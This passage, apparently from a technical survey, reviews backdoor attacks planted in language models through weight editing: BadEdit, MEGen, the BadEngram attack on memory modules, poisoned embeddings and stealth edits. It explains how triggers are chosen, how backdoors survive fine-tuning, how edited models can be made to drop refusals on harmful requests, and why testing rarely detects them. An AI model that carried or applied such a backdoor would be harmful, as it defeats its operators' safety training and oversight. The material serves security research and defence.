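| Fine-tuning | 15 | 200 seconds | 73.7% | 24.9% |
| BadEdit | 15 | 120 seconds | 100% | 0.4% |

The last column is relative to the unedited model, which answered 44.5% of the questions in CoQA, a set of conversations about short texts, with exactly the right words. The model fine-tuned on all the data answered 31.6% that way, and the BadEdit model 44.3%. Fine-tuning did nearly as much damage with 15 examples as with 67,349, which suggests the damage comes from training the whole model on one narrow task. BadEdit changed 31 million of GPT-2 XL's 1.5 billion parameters, about 2%, and about 3% of GPT-J's.

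The comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning. Li and colleagues poisoned half of the full training set to raise fine-tuning's attack success rate, and poisoning a smaller share might have done less harm to the model's other performance.

On the attacked tasks, the edited models did about as well as clean ones when the input had no trigger. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, clean GPT-2 XL classified 86.12% of reviews correctly and the BadEdit model 86.08%, while a model fine-tuned on 15 examples fell to 52.64%. The results without worked examples are less informative, because even the clean model got only 57.8% right when choosing between two labels. On the opinion task, the edited GPT-2 XL's answers to ordinary questions were 98% similar to the original model's.

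Li and colleagues did not report a false activation rate for the two classification tasks. They used accuracy on clean inputs instead, which misses false activations that produce the correct answer, such as when the backdoor fires on a review that really is negative.

Some of their further tests bear on what a defender would look for:

- **Location.** On GPT-2 XL the attack worked almost every time when they edited layers 15 to 35, and notably less well in the first ten or last five. A defender therefore can't check only the layers where facts are thought to sit.
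- **Choice of trigger.** Rare words and odd phrases gave attack success rates of 94% to 100%, while two common words gave 86% to 92%. Li and colleagues suspect that the model has already learned common words too well, and in too many uses, for an edit to tie them to one output.
- **Wording of the answer.** When the prompt asked for "Bad" instead of "Negative", the rate on film reviews fell from 100% to 61% on GPT-2 XL and 58% on GPT-J. Much of the planted link thus leads to a particular word, and a tester who varies the answer options would see uneven behaviour.

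BadEdit also worked on Falcon-7B and on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, with attack success rates between 92% and 100% and accuracy losses of at most 3.2%. Larger models needed more examples to reach the same success rate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their targets were simple and that the method may struggle with subtler triggers, such as a whole sentence or a grammatical pattern.

### Why later fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place

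People who download a model often train it further on their own data, but this may not remove a backdoor. The gradient for a single token is the product of an error signal e and the layer's input k, so a training step of size η changes the layer's output for the trigger's key k_b by −η e (kᵀk_b). If the keys from the clean training texts have small dot products with k_b, the layer's response to the trigger hardly changes. Li and colleagues chose rare words as triggers partly for this reason, since clean training data will seldom contain them. This argument covers only the edited matrix, and training also changes the layers that produce the key and those that use the output.

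To test whether the backdoors persisted, they trained the backdoored models for three passes over clean data, updating all the weights. The clean data was the task's full training set for the two classification tasks and a general set of instructions for the other two.

| Task | GPT-2 XL, before and after | GPT-J, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% → 100% | 100% → 89.3% |
| News topics | 99.95% → 99.9% | 100% → 85.1% |
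| Mother tongue | 99.8% → 99.9% | 99.97% → 99.85% |
| Opinions | 96.4% → 82.5% | 96.9% → 84.4% |

After the clean training, none of the rival backdoors had an attack success rate above 44% on the classification tasks. But they were also planted using only 15 examples, and several barely worked before the clean training, so the experiment doesn't show that edited backdoors last longer than well-trained ones.

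Other work suggests that trained backdoors can last just as well. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), 17 models backdoored by fine-tuning had an average attack success rate of 99% after one pass of clean fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a trained backdoor designed to persist, which kept a success rate of 99% to 100% across the models tested.

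The kind of further training also matters. In one experiment in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, updating the full model on programming and school maths alone reduced attack success on film reviews to 67% and accuracy on clean reviews to 81%. With film reviews mixed back into the training data, the attack succeeded every time and accuracy was 88%. The backdoor seems to depend partly on the model's ability to do the task, so a user who preserves that ability also preserves the backdoor. None of these studies includes the same comparison for an edited backdoor, but BadEdit's survival after training on the attacked task fits the pattern.

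### MEGen and open-ended text

A backdoor in a model that writes whole paragraphs can do more harm than producing a wrong label. In *MEGen*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor that lets the model carry out the requested task and then steers the text towards terrorism. In one case, the model summarised a news story about a former baseball player, then called him dangerous and said he should be arrested.

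The method uses MEMIT's update on five of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7b-chat, their main test model. At that model's dimensions this comes to about 225 million parameters, or 3% of the total, close to BadEdit's share. The ranges below cover edits built from 5 to 30 examples, for prompts without worked examples:

| Task | Attack success rate | False activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 99.9–100% | 0–0.5% |
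| Topics of news stories | 99.8–100% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Factual statements | 63–94% | 0–0.1% |
| News summaries | 92–98% | 0.6–1.4% |
| Finding places, organisations and other names in text | 99.7–100% | 0–0.4% |

Using more examples for the edit did not make the backdoor stronger. The edit that used the most examples had a 63% success rate on factual statements. Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the attack's success rate on news topics to between 67% and 99%.

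The way Qiu and colleagues counted successes probably favours the attack a little. They searched each output for keywords, sent the failures to GPT-4, and then checked by hand those that still failed. They did not recheck the successes, so any mistaken ones stayed in the count. News texts can also mention terrorism for ordinary reasons, which may be why summaries have the highest false activation rate.

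The edit did little visible harm to Llama-2-7b-chat. After the edit, the model's summaries scored between 27.0 and 27.6 on ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, compared with 28.0 before. Qiu and colleagues take the name-finding scores as a sign of improvement, but even the clean model scored below 16%, which is too low for the test to reveal much damage.

The edit did much more damage to Baichuan2-7b-chat, a Chinese open model. Its accuracy on clean film reviews fell from 89.9% to 70.8%, although the false activation rate was only 0.45%. The edit had harmed the model in some way other than making the planted text appear, so a low false activation rate doesn't prove that an edit is harmless. A user who tested the model on ordinary reviews before training it further could have noticed the damage. After further training on the full set of reviews, its accuracy was 96.55%,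 the same as that of a clean model trained in the same way, but the backdoor still worked 96.3% of the time.

That further training used QLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs few computing resources because it freezes a model's own weights and trains small matrices added beside them. The edited weights therefore stayed unchanged. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the attack success rate after QLoRA was between 92% and 98%, so the added matrices did not cancel the backdoor. This does not show whether the backdoor would survive training that changed the edited weights themselves, but the result matters in practice because many users fine-tune with QLoRA.

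MEGen also makes the trigger harder to spot in the input. It inserts an ordinary word that fits the user's instruction, rather than a rare word as BadEdit does, and ties the edit to the combination of that word and the one before it. Qiu and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the altered inputs, which is lower when text is more predictable and natural. MEGen's inputs scored 37 on film reviews and 83 on news summaries, compared with 51 and 146 for BadEdit's. A filter that flags strange words would therefore be less likely to stop MEGen.

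An ordinary trigger is risky for the attacker because an innocent user may type it and set off the backdoor by accident. Qiu and colleagues measured false activations only on inputs without the trigger, so their figures don't show how often this would happen. They also tested 100 rewordings of the instructions for reviews and for news topics, with average attack success rates of 99% and 95%. Each rewording got its own trigger and its own edit, so the test shows that the method can be applied repeatedly, but not whether a single backdoor would keep working when users word their requests differently.

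### Other groups, newer models and defenders who search

BadEdit did less well when other researchers ran it. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, found markedly lower attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct than on smaller models, and attributed this to larger models having more redundant parameters. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Li and colleagues reported success rates of 92% to 100% on the base versions of Llama 2, including one with 13 billion parameters. The two Llama models in the benchmark had also been trained to follow instructions, so its results can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of size.

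Safety training is another obstacle to planting backdoors. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DualEdit*, found that an edited model may begin to comply with a harmful request and then go back to refusing. Their method makes this less common. In their tests on three safety-trained models with seven or eight billion parameters, BadEdit made the models comply with 46% to 67% of harmful requests when the trigger was present.

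The edited models also complied with 6% to 24% of harmful requests without the trigger. The unedited models complied with 5% to 34%, so much of that compliance existed before the attack. On one set of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get a model to break its safety rules, Qwen2.5-7B edited with BadEdit complied 49% of the time with the trigger and 24% without it, so that backdoor would not give an attacker reliable control.

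These figures don't strictly replicate the original result, because getting a model to produce harmful content is harder than flipping a label. Jiang and colleagues also ran BadEdit as a baseline for their own method, and researchers seldom tune a baseline as carefully as its inventors did. Still, a rate near 100% seems to reflect simple targets and models with little safety training. MEGen did much better on a chat model, but its edit let the model do the requested task and only added text to the answer, so it didn't have to overcome a refusal.

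The edited models are small by present standards. None of the three groups that designed these attacks edited a model with more than 13 billion parameters, and the newest models they edited date from 2024. Li and colleagues found that larger models need more examples, which hints that the attack gets harder with size. But going from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters raised the number only slightly, and a few dozen examples would still take an attacker almost no effort to produce.

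The defender in these experiments is mostly passive. Li and colleagues considered a defender who fine-tunes the model and one who searches the training data for poisoned examples. The search finds nothing, because an editing attack leaves no poisoned dataset for the victim to inspect. Qiu and colleagues tested whether the trigger stands out in the input. Neither group tested whether a defender with a clean copy of the model could find the altered weights.

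A defender can counter backdoors planted by fine-tuning far better by searching the weights than by only training on clean data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a defense that compares the suspect weights with a clean reference to find the most likely trigger word, then automatically applies an edit aimed at that word. Across the 17 models, the edit cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 14%. In 14 of them, the rate fell below 10% without notable harm to accuracy or fluency. When the only reference was the base model, the average was 22% and 11 models met the same standard. Aiming the edit at a random word left the rate at 65%, so most of the benefit came from finding the right word.

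The repair lowered clean accuracy from 87% to 82% on average, but the results varied widely between models, and a few were badly damaged. The method also looks for a single word, while MEGen's edits respond to a pair of words. It is an open question whether the method would find a BadEdit or MEGen backdoor, though the low rank of such edits might make them easier to find than the changes left by fine-tuning.

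Qiu and colleagues prefer to alter existing weights, partly because they think added parameters make an edit easier to detect. However, in *Backdoor in Seconds*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024) placed a backdoor in a codebook added to image models. Other entries in the codebook improve the model, which gives users a reason to keep the codebook.

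## Experiments that confine a backdoor to a memory module

If a model ships with a memory module, an attacker can hide a backdoor there without adding any parameters. Two memory module designs appeared in 2026: Engram, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a close relative in Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Fogel and colleagues planted backdoors in both with an attack called BadEngram. The attack has an older precedent, because every language model already reads one table, its token embeddings, row by row.

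### One row of the word-embedding table

A language model turns text into vectors with a word-embedding table, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked this table in BERT, a Google model that researchers often train to classify text. They picked a rare word as the trigger and changed only its row, one of about 30,000, until BERT assigned the attacker's chosen label to texts containing the word. They report that the attack almost never failed on tasks such as classifying film reviews, and that BERT lost no accuracy on texts without the trigger.

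When the trigger word is absent, the model never reads the changed row, so its prediction is exactly the same as before the attack. Weight editors such as ROME can only approximate this, because every input passes through the matrix they change. Since the change couldn't affect clean texts, Yang and colleagues didn't need data from the victim's task and could use general text from Wikipedia.

*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) applies the idea to a shared model that many participants train together, each on their own data. Rare words hardly occur in anyone's clean data, so a malicious participant can rewrite their embedding rows with little or no effect on the main task. An operator who keeps updating a model and can't vouch for every update is in a similar position.

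Yang and colleagues also rescaled the changed row to its original length, so a search for unusually large rows would miss it. Comparing the model with a clean copy would still find the row immediately, and because each row belongs to one token, it would also reveal the trigger. Even without a clean copy, a tester could insert each of the 30,000 tokens into a few texts and look for one that always produces the same label, so few backdoors stored in a countable set of entries would be easier to find.

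One variant of the attack, described in *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022), changes the rows of several words and fires only when all of them are present, so a tester who inserts one word at a time would miss it. RIPPLES, an attack from 2020, replaced the trigger word's row with an average of other words' rows, as *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) explains, but it also trained the rest of the model on poisoned data.

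Some backdoors in similar models do not depend on the embedding table. *Apple of Sodom* (2022) combined the embedding table of a backdoored model with the remaining layers of a clean one, and the result behaved like the clean model. Combining the clean table with the backdoored model's remaining layers preserved the backdoor, so replacing the table would not have removed it.

### How Engram reads its tables

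Engram has rows for short phrases instead of single words. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, designed it because ordinary models spend several early layers working out that a string of tokens such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" names one person, which a lookup could settle immediately. For each token, an Engram module does the following:

1. It takes the phrases formed by the last two and the last three tokens. At the end of "the Space Needle", these would be "Space Needle" and "the Space Needle" if each word is one token. Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, so "Apple" and "apple" count as the same.
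2. A hash function, a fixed piece of arithmetic that turns an input into a random-looking number, converts each phrase into a row number. Engram uses several hash functions, each with its own table, so that two phrases that happen to share a row in one table rarely share rows in all of them. The main test model uses eight for each phrase length, which makes 16 rows per token.
3. The module joins these rows end to end into one vector e. Two matrices then turn e into a key, k = W_K e, and a value, v = W_V e.
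4. A gate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the value enters the model. The module computes it by comparing the key with the token's current vector h, which already carries information from earlier words.
5. The module adds α v to h, after a small filter has mixed in the results from a few earlier positions, and the layer continues as usual.

The fusion parameters are the two matrices, the filter and the scaling factors used in the comparison. The formula for the gate is

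α = σ( norm(h) · norm(k) / √d )

where d is the length of the vectors, norm rescales a vector so that its entries have an average square of 1, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. After this rescaling both vectors have length √d, so, leaving the learned scaling factors aside, the formula reduces to α = σ(√d cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. In the main test model d is 2,560 and √d is about 51. A cosine of 0.05 then gives a gate of 0.93, and a cosine of −0.05 gives 0.07. If the memory has nothing to do with the context, the cosine is near zero and the gate is half open. This matters for the attack, because whatever an attacker puts in a row can enter the model at half strength without any change to the gate.

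Because the row numbers depend only on the text, anyone can work out in advance which rows the model will read for a phrase. When Cheng and colleagues kept a table with 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory and fetched its rows early, text generation slowed by at most 2.8%. Working back from a row to a phrase is harder because many phrases share each row.

Switching the module off would not be a practical defence. When Cheng and colleagues suppressed Engram's output in a trained model, its scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their original level, while its reading comprehension scores stayed at 81% to 93%. Some of the drop may come from suddenly running the model without a module it was trained to use, but the model clearly keeps much of its factual knowledge in Engram's tables.

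### The per-layer embedding in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, released in August 2026, has 125 billion parameters in its main network and another 51 billion in phrase tables. In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team calls the module an n-gram embedding layer, while Fogel and colleagues call it a per-layer embedding. Like Engram, it hashes, reads, gates and adds, in that order. The model has only one such module, placed at the second layer so that the computer can fetch the rows while the first layer runs. The model also keeps four parallel versions of each token's vector, and the module scores the memory against each of them.

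In the Qwen team's smaller test models, adding the module's tables raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 45.4 to 47.9. Scores did not clearly improve when the team kept the total number of parameters fixed by cutting other parts of the network. The tables' main advantage is that they add capacity without taking up space on expensive chips.

### A backdoor in 72 rows and the fusion parameters

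Fogel and colleagues published BadEngram in September 2026. They first attacked a tiny model they had built for the purpose, with 14.2 million parameters and an Engram module in each of its four layers. Its task, which they call tool selection, is an artificial puzzle. The model receives 64 tokens and must choose one of five classes, and the right answer depends only on the first token. The trigger was a run of six tokens that never appear in ordinary inputs, and the planted behaviour was to choose one particular class. They tested the attack on 2,000 pairs of inputs that differed only in the trigger, and the attacker's class was never the right answer.

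The trigger contains five pairs and four triples of neighbouring tokens. With two hash functions per phrase length, these phrases read 18 rows in each layer, or 72 of the model's roughly 131,000 rows. Fogel and colleagues tried attacks that could change different parts of the memory module and nothing else:

| What the attack could change | Runs | Attack success rate | False activation rate | Accuracy on ordinary inputs |
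|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 rows | 1 | 30.5% | 0% | 99.95% |
| Fusion parameters | 3 | 90.3% | 0.4% | 98.5% |
| 72 rows and fusion parameters | 3 | 96.6% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| About 39,000 rows and fusion parameters | 3 | 95.9% | 0.4% | 89.3% |

The attack on 72 rows and the fusion parameters worked best, but most of what it changed was outside the rows, which hold 2,304 numbers compared with 270,336 fusion parameters. An attack on the rows alone reached only 30.5%, though Fogel and colleagues ran it once and treat it as exploratory, so a better attempt might do more.

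With every row frozen, changing the fusion parameters alone gave a 90.3% success rate. The three runs ranged from 84.6% to 97.4%, but all started from the same clean model, so the range doesn't show how much the result would vary between models. Changing only the parameters that compute the gate failed in all three runs. Changing only those that process the value reached about 96% success in two runs and failed completely in the third.

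Changing 39,000 rows instead of 72 did not make the attack more successful, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by ten points. Fogel and colleagues counted how often 20,000 clean inputs read the changed rows. Every input read some of the 39,000, with an average of about 303 reads per input. Only 42% of the inputs read any of the 72, with an average of 0.55 reads per input.

These counts arise because clean inputs, which never contain the trigger, have phrases that happen to hash to the changed rows. An input of 64 tokens contains 63 pairs and 62 triples, so with two hash functions and four layers the model makes 1,000 reads per input. If those reads fell at random on 131,000 rows, an average of 0.55 would land on the 72 changed rows and about 298 on the 39,000. Fogel and colleagues don't establish how much of the lost accuracy these shared reads explain. A table with far more rows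 would have fewer shared reads, so a narrow edit would affect clean inputs even less.

### What the interventions prove

A high attack success rate doesn't show how the backdoor works, since the rest of the model also sees the trigger. Fogel and colleagues therefore took the model with 72 changed rows and altered one step of its memory module at a time, leaving the trigger in the text:

| Intervention | Attack success rate |
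|---|---|
| None | 96.6% |
| Read the rows that the same input without the trigger would read | 0.13% |
| Read the trigger's rows, but with their contents from the clean model | 0.15% |
| Close the gates over the trigger | 0.32% |
| Compute the gates with the clean fusion parameters | 95.1% |
| Compute the values with the clean fusion parameters | 8.9% |

With clean addresses, the backdoor almost never fired, even though the attention layers could still read the trigger, so the attack depends on the trigger sending the module to particular rows. With clean contents, the module looked up those rows but retrieved what the original model had stored there, and the attack failed again. The changed contents are therefore also necessary, at least for this version of the attack. Closing the gates shows that the harm reaches the rest of the model only through what the module adds at the trigger.

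The attack depends mainly on the values in the fusion parameters. Replacing the gates with clean ones left the attack almost fully effective, whereas replacing the values nearly stopped it. Over the trigger, the clean model's gates averaged about 0.57, close to the half-open value that the formula gives for unrelated vectors. The attack raised this average to 0.68 in one run and lowered it to 0.52 and 0.55 in the other two, so a defender could not reliably detect it by looking for gates that open unusually wide.

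Fogel and colleagues also transplanted the memory module's outputs from the attacked model into the clean one. Transplanting all of them reproduced the full 96.6% success rate, but the two models are identical outside the module, so this mainly confirms that the experiment worked as intended. Transplanting only the outputs at the trigger and just after it gave 70.8%, so most of the behaviour, though not all, comes from those few positions. Nearly all of the effect came from the first of the four modules. Replacing its output at the trigger with the clean model's cut the success rate to 0.12%, while doing the same at any later module left it above 94%.

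The backdoor depends on the order of the trigger tokens as well as their presence. The attack success rate stayed at about 94% to 95% when the whole trigger moved slightly left or right, but reversing the trigger cut the rate to 0.12% because the reversed phrases hash to different rows. The first five of the six tokens gave a success rate of about 80%, while the first four gave 12%. A tester who guessed part of the trigger would therefore learn little until the guess was nearly complete.

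### Results on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

For the large model, Fogel and colleagues changed only the module's fusion parameters and left the main network and all 51 billion table parameters untouched. The fusion parameters make up 0.019% of the model, compared with the 2% to 3% that BadEdit alters. The planted behaviour was to comply with harmful requests. They tested it on held-out requests from two public collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, and trained a separate attacked version for each. The test requests were wrapped in a prompt meant to get past refusals.

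| Condition | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Clean model, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Attacked model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Attacked model, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The trigger made the attacked model comply with about half of the requests or somewhat more, well below the small model's 96.6%. The test sets are small, so the two triggered rates have standard errors of 4.7 and 6.8 points. A true activation rate of several per cent could still produce no activations in 50 tries.

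GPT-4o labelled the outputs, and Fogel and colleagues then excluded answers that restated the request without supplying anything harmful. On AdvBench, this lowered the rate of harmful outputs from 84% (42 outputs) to 64% (32 outputs). They also report that a human annotator who reviewed all 165 triggered outputs disagreed with GPT-4o on only two. These results are hard to reconcile unless the annotator accepted most of the ten excluded AdvBench outputs as harmful, in which case 64% is too low, or the comparison used labels that already reflected the exclusion.

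The backdoor worked on a different set of requests from the one used to train it, and it could be built with a different trigger. The version trained on AdvBench complied with 45.0% of HarmBench requests when the trigger was present and 2.5% when it was absent. Another version used a trigger made of ordinary words that shares no table rows with the original trigger. It complied with 67.0% of HarmBench requests with the trigger and 0.0% without it. Fogel and colleagues suggest that the trigger turns off refusals in general and the model's existing knowledge supplies the content, which would explain why such a small change is enough.

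Evidence that the attacked model otherwise behaves normally is more limited. On 100 factual questions without the trigger, it answered 84% correctly, compared with 87% for the clean model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fogel and colleagues ran this check on only one of the attacked versions and report no broader benchmarks.

They also attached an untrained Engram module to DeepSeek's older 7B chat model and trained it for the attack. The model then complied with 79.5% of harmful requests with the trigger and 23.9% without it, but the original model already complied with 27.3%. Of the 58 requests that the model refused in all the other conditions, it complied with 82.8% when the trigger was present. Fogel and colleagues liken this case to a malicious add-on, because the module had never served a legitimate purpose.

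All these results come from one group, and outsiders will find them hard to check because Fogel and colleagues planned to release their evaluation code only to reviewers and do not publish the attacked weights. They intervened only in the small model, so nobody has shown which step of the module carries the backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They checked that the small model's backdoor survived saving and reloading but, unlike Li and colleagues, who tested this for BadEdit, did not check whether either backdoor survives further training. Only a few models have memory modules of this kind so far, so the experiments show that such a backdoor is possible but give little evidence of how well it would work in other designs.

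### An empty list of changed rows

A defender with a clean copy could compare the tables row by row and use the changed rows to find suspicious phrases. After the attack on 72 rows, the list of changed rows would be short. The small model's vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, so the defender could hash all million possible pairs and see which ones land on changed rows. In each layer, the trigger's five pairs change five rows in each of two tables with 8,191 rows. A random pair has a chance of (5/8,191)², or about one in 2.7 million, of hashing to a changed row in both tables. The defender could therefore expect to find the trigger's five pairs, along with fewer than one false match on average. Fogel and colleagues do not report trying this, but it follows from the design.

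After an attack on the fusion parameters, the list of changed slots is empty, even though the model drops its refusals when the trigger appears. Every row passes through the same matrix W_V before it reaches the rest of the model. An attacker who can write to the table changes the vector e retrieved for the trigger, while an attacker who can write only to the fusion parameters can add a change D to the matrix, so that the module adds α(W_V + D)e instead of αW_V e. The rows stay the same, but the altered matrix responds to them much as a feed-forward layer edited with ROME responds to the key for the Space Needle.

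The fusion-only attack has more side effects because the altered matrix also processes the rows of every other phrase. In the small model, it had a false activation rate of 0.42%, compared with 0.10% when the rows could change too, and it reduced ordinary accuracy slightly more. The size of these differences is uncertain because each attack was run only three times and the results varied considerably.

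The fusion parameters are easy to check against a clean copy. Fogel and colleagues compared their clean and attacked Qwen files and found differences in exactly the six blocks of weights they had altered. They also supply a verifier that checks the files against a signed list before loading. Such a comparison reveals that someone changed the module but gives no hint of the trigger, because the same matrix is applied to every phrase and has no entries for particular ones.

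Repair also depends more on the fusion parameters than on the slots. When Fogel and colleagues combined the 72 changed rows with clean fusion parameters, the attack success rate fell to 0.85%, and the same repair would exactly restore the original model after the fusion-only attack. Restoring only the rows reduced the first attack's success rate to 0.10% but would do nothing against the fusion-only attack. An operator who teaches a model new facts by writing only to its slots could therefore freeze the fusion parameters and treat any change to them as a warning sign.

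## Mathematical limits on finding a narrow edit by testing

A defender who has no clean copy of a model can still ask it questions and look for wrong answers. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, proved how rarely such testing would find an edit that responds to a single prompt. They developed these edits to correct one known mistake without changing anything else, and pointed out that an attacker could use them too. In their example, a customer-service chatbot refuses a request for a free car but agrees when the same request contains particular typos.

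### A neuron that recognises one prompt

A stealth edit overwrites one key and its value in a feed-forward layer. The new key detects the trigger, and the new value makes the model give the chosen answer.

The detector works because the layer first rescales each vector, which in effect places it on a sphere of radius 1. Every prompt then corresponds to a point on the sphere, given by the vector at its last token. If τ is the point for the trigger and x the point for some other prompt, the detector fires when

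x · τ ≥ 1 − θ

Since both vectors have length 1, the product x · τ is the cosine of the angle between them. The detector fires inside a small round cap centred on the trigger. θ sets the size of the cap, which extended about six degrees from its centre in the experiments. Outside the cap, the neuron's output is close to zero, so the edit adds almost nothing to the model's calculations, unlike an edit made with ROME.

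### Intrinsic dimension and Theorem 2

How often an ordinary prompt lands in the cap depends on how widely the model spreads its prompts over the sphere. Sutton and colleagues measure the spread with a quantity called intrinsic dimension. Draw two prompts at random from some collection D, and let x and y be their points. Then

n(D, δ) = −1 − log₂ P( (x − y) · y ≥ δ )

where P is the probability that the condition holds. On the sphere, the condition reduces to x · y ≥ 1 + δ, and for the slightly negative δ used here it means that the two points lie close together. The rarer such pairs are, the larger n is. The name comes from the case of points spread evenly through a solid ball in d dimensions, where n equals d at δ = 0.

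Theorem 2 concerns a fixed trigger and a random test prompt p from D:

P( p activates the edit ) ≤ 2^(−(1 + n)/2), with n taken at δ = 2θ(θ − 2)

To prove this, let q be the probability on the left. Two independent random prompts both activate the edit with probability q². If they do, both lie in the cap, so the angle between them is at most twice the cap's angular radius. δ in the theorem is chosen so that two prompts count as close exactly when the angle between them is within this limit. By the definition of n, two random prompts are that close with probability 2^(−(1 + n)), so q² is at most 2^(−(1 + n)), and taking the square root gives the bound.

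| Intrinsic dimension n | Random pairs that are close | Highest possible activation rate | Highest expected activations in a million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 in 33,000 | 0.55% | 5,500 |
| 20 | 1 in 2.1 million | 0.07% | 690 |
| 40 | 1 in 2.2 trillion | 0.00007% | 0.67 |

At n = 20 the limit is about 7 in ten thousand per prompt. At n = 40 it is about 7 in ten million, so a million random prompts would activate the edit less than once on average.

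The square root allows for the worst case, in which all the close pairs in the collection cluster around the trigger. A trigger far from other prompts would be activated much less often. The guarantee is also weaker when a tester suspects a subject and asks only about it, because those prompts lie closer together, which lowers n.

### Theorem 3 and random triggers

In Theorem 3 the test prompt is fixed and the attacker draws the trigger at random from a collection T, for example all the ways of mistyping one sentence:

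P( the fixed prompt activates the edit ) ≤ 2^(−(1 + n)/2), with n now measured on T

The bound applies even to testers who choose their prompts carefully. A tester who knows T still gains little, as long as the attacker draws the trigger after the tester has fixed the prompts. The chance that at least one prompt in a list activates the edit is at most the bound times the length of the list. At n = 20, a list of 100 prompts has at most a 7% chance of finding the edit. The attacker can also plan better, because only the attacker knows T and can estimate its intrinsic dimension beforehand.

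Sutton and colleagues tried two kinds of random trigger: prompts with typing errors and prompts preceded by an unrelated sentence, such as one from Wikipedia. They discarded any trigger whose edit was also activated by the original prompt. They report that other mistyped versions of the same prompt were unlikely to activate the detector.

### Checks on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba

The experiments used two transformers, Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, and Mamba 1.4B, which has no attention layers. In the largest test, Sutton and colleagues put 10,000 edits into one extra block, which they call a jet-pack, with one detector row per edit. They then ran prompts from Wikipedia and 10,877 other prompts from the dataset that supplied the edits. They counted a prompt as an activation if it triggered any edit.

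| Model | Edits that worked | Wikipedia prompts: measured | Wikipedia prompts: limit from Theorem 2 | Similar prompts: measured | Similar prompts: limit from Theorem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 0% | 0.07% | 0.08% | 0.18% |
| GPT-J | 100% | 0% | 0.22% | 0.02% | 0.27% |
| Mamba 1.4B | 100% | 0% | 0.05% | 0.06% | 0.48% |

The theorem limits how often a single edit can fire, so 10,000 edits together could fire far more often without violating it. In practice, all 10,000 together fired less often than the theorem allows for one.

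These limits imply that the models' intrinsic dimensions were between about 14 and 21. The case of n = 40 is therefore hypothetical for these models, and at their real dimensions the theorem alone would allow hundreds or thousands of activations in a million prompts. The measurements are better evidence that such edits are hard to find. Sutton and colleagues also ran 1,000 separate detectors on texts of many kinds. None of the Llama detectors fired on any of 9,710 texts, a total of 9.7 million detector-text pairs. The GPT-J detectors did not fire either, and the Mamba detectors fired on 0.016% of texts on average.

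The guarantee is weaker where intrinsic dimension is low, as it is in the early layers, particularly in Mamba. Intrinsic dimension is highest about halfway through a model. Widening the cap from six degrees around the trigger to about 18 also raised the theoretical limit to roughly 10% or more in most layers. An attacker who wants an edit to cover many wordings therefore has to give up some secrecy.

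A stealth edit barely changes a model's scores on general benchmarks. On a short version of ARC, a test of school science questions, GPT-J scored 48.9% before editing and 48.4% after each of three edits. The score was also 48.4% when Sutton and colleagues deleted the old key without replacing it, so the loss came from the deletion, not the new detector. They also found that one ROME edit raised perplexity on text generated by the original model by 3.6% for Llama 3 8B and 6.8% for GPT-J, while one stealth edit raised it by less than 0.1% for either model.

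### GRACE entries as stealth edits

Sutton and colleagues argue that GRACE, whose codebook replaces a layer's output when the input's vector is near a stored key, uses a variant of the same mechanism. On a sphere of radius 1, the squared distance between x and τ is 2 − 2(x · τ), so x · τ ≥ 1 − θ exactly when x lies within √(2θ) of τ. The detector's cap is therefore equivalent to a GRACE radius, and the six-degree cap corresponds to a radius of 0.1.

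Testers would therefore find a codebook entry about as hard to hit as a stealth edit. GRACE's limit on the chance of a hit is slightly higher because the jet-pack subtracts an average vector before rescaling, which spreads the prompts out more. In layer 18 of GPT-J, Sutton and colleagues measured an intrinsic dimension of 13.9 for GRACE and 16.7 for the jet-pack. The formula then gives limits of about 0.6% and 0.2% per prompt, although the two methods had similar false activation rates in practice. The equivalence assumes that GRACE's radii stay fixed, and when GRACE widens a radius to cover related edits, more ordinary prompts fall inside it.

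The difference between these designs matters more to someone who can inspect the model's weights. In an existing layer, nothing marks the edited key among thousands of learned ones. A jet-pack, like a codebook, holds only edits, so an operator can list its rows and delete any one without touching the others. Sutton and colleagues also note that comparing the jet-pack's rows reveals edits that interfere.

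Neither theorem applies to an auditor who starts from the list. The theorems limit the chance that a piece of text will hit a key, but this auditor could switch on each row by hand and read what the model writes. That takes 10,000 trials for 10,000 rows, whereas hitting one particular edit with random prompts at n = 40 would take about 1.5 million trials on average, even at the highest rate the theorem allows. Sutton and colleagues do not report such an audit, and its results might be hard to interpret because they tune each value to produce its answer after one specific prompt. The argument also doesn't apply to Engram, which finds its rows by hashing the text instead of measuring distances.

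### What a narrow trigger costs the attacker

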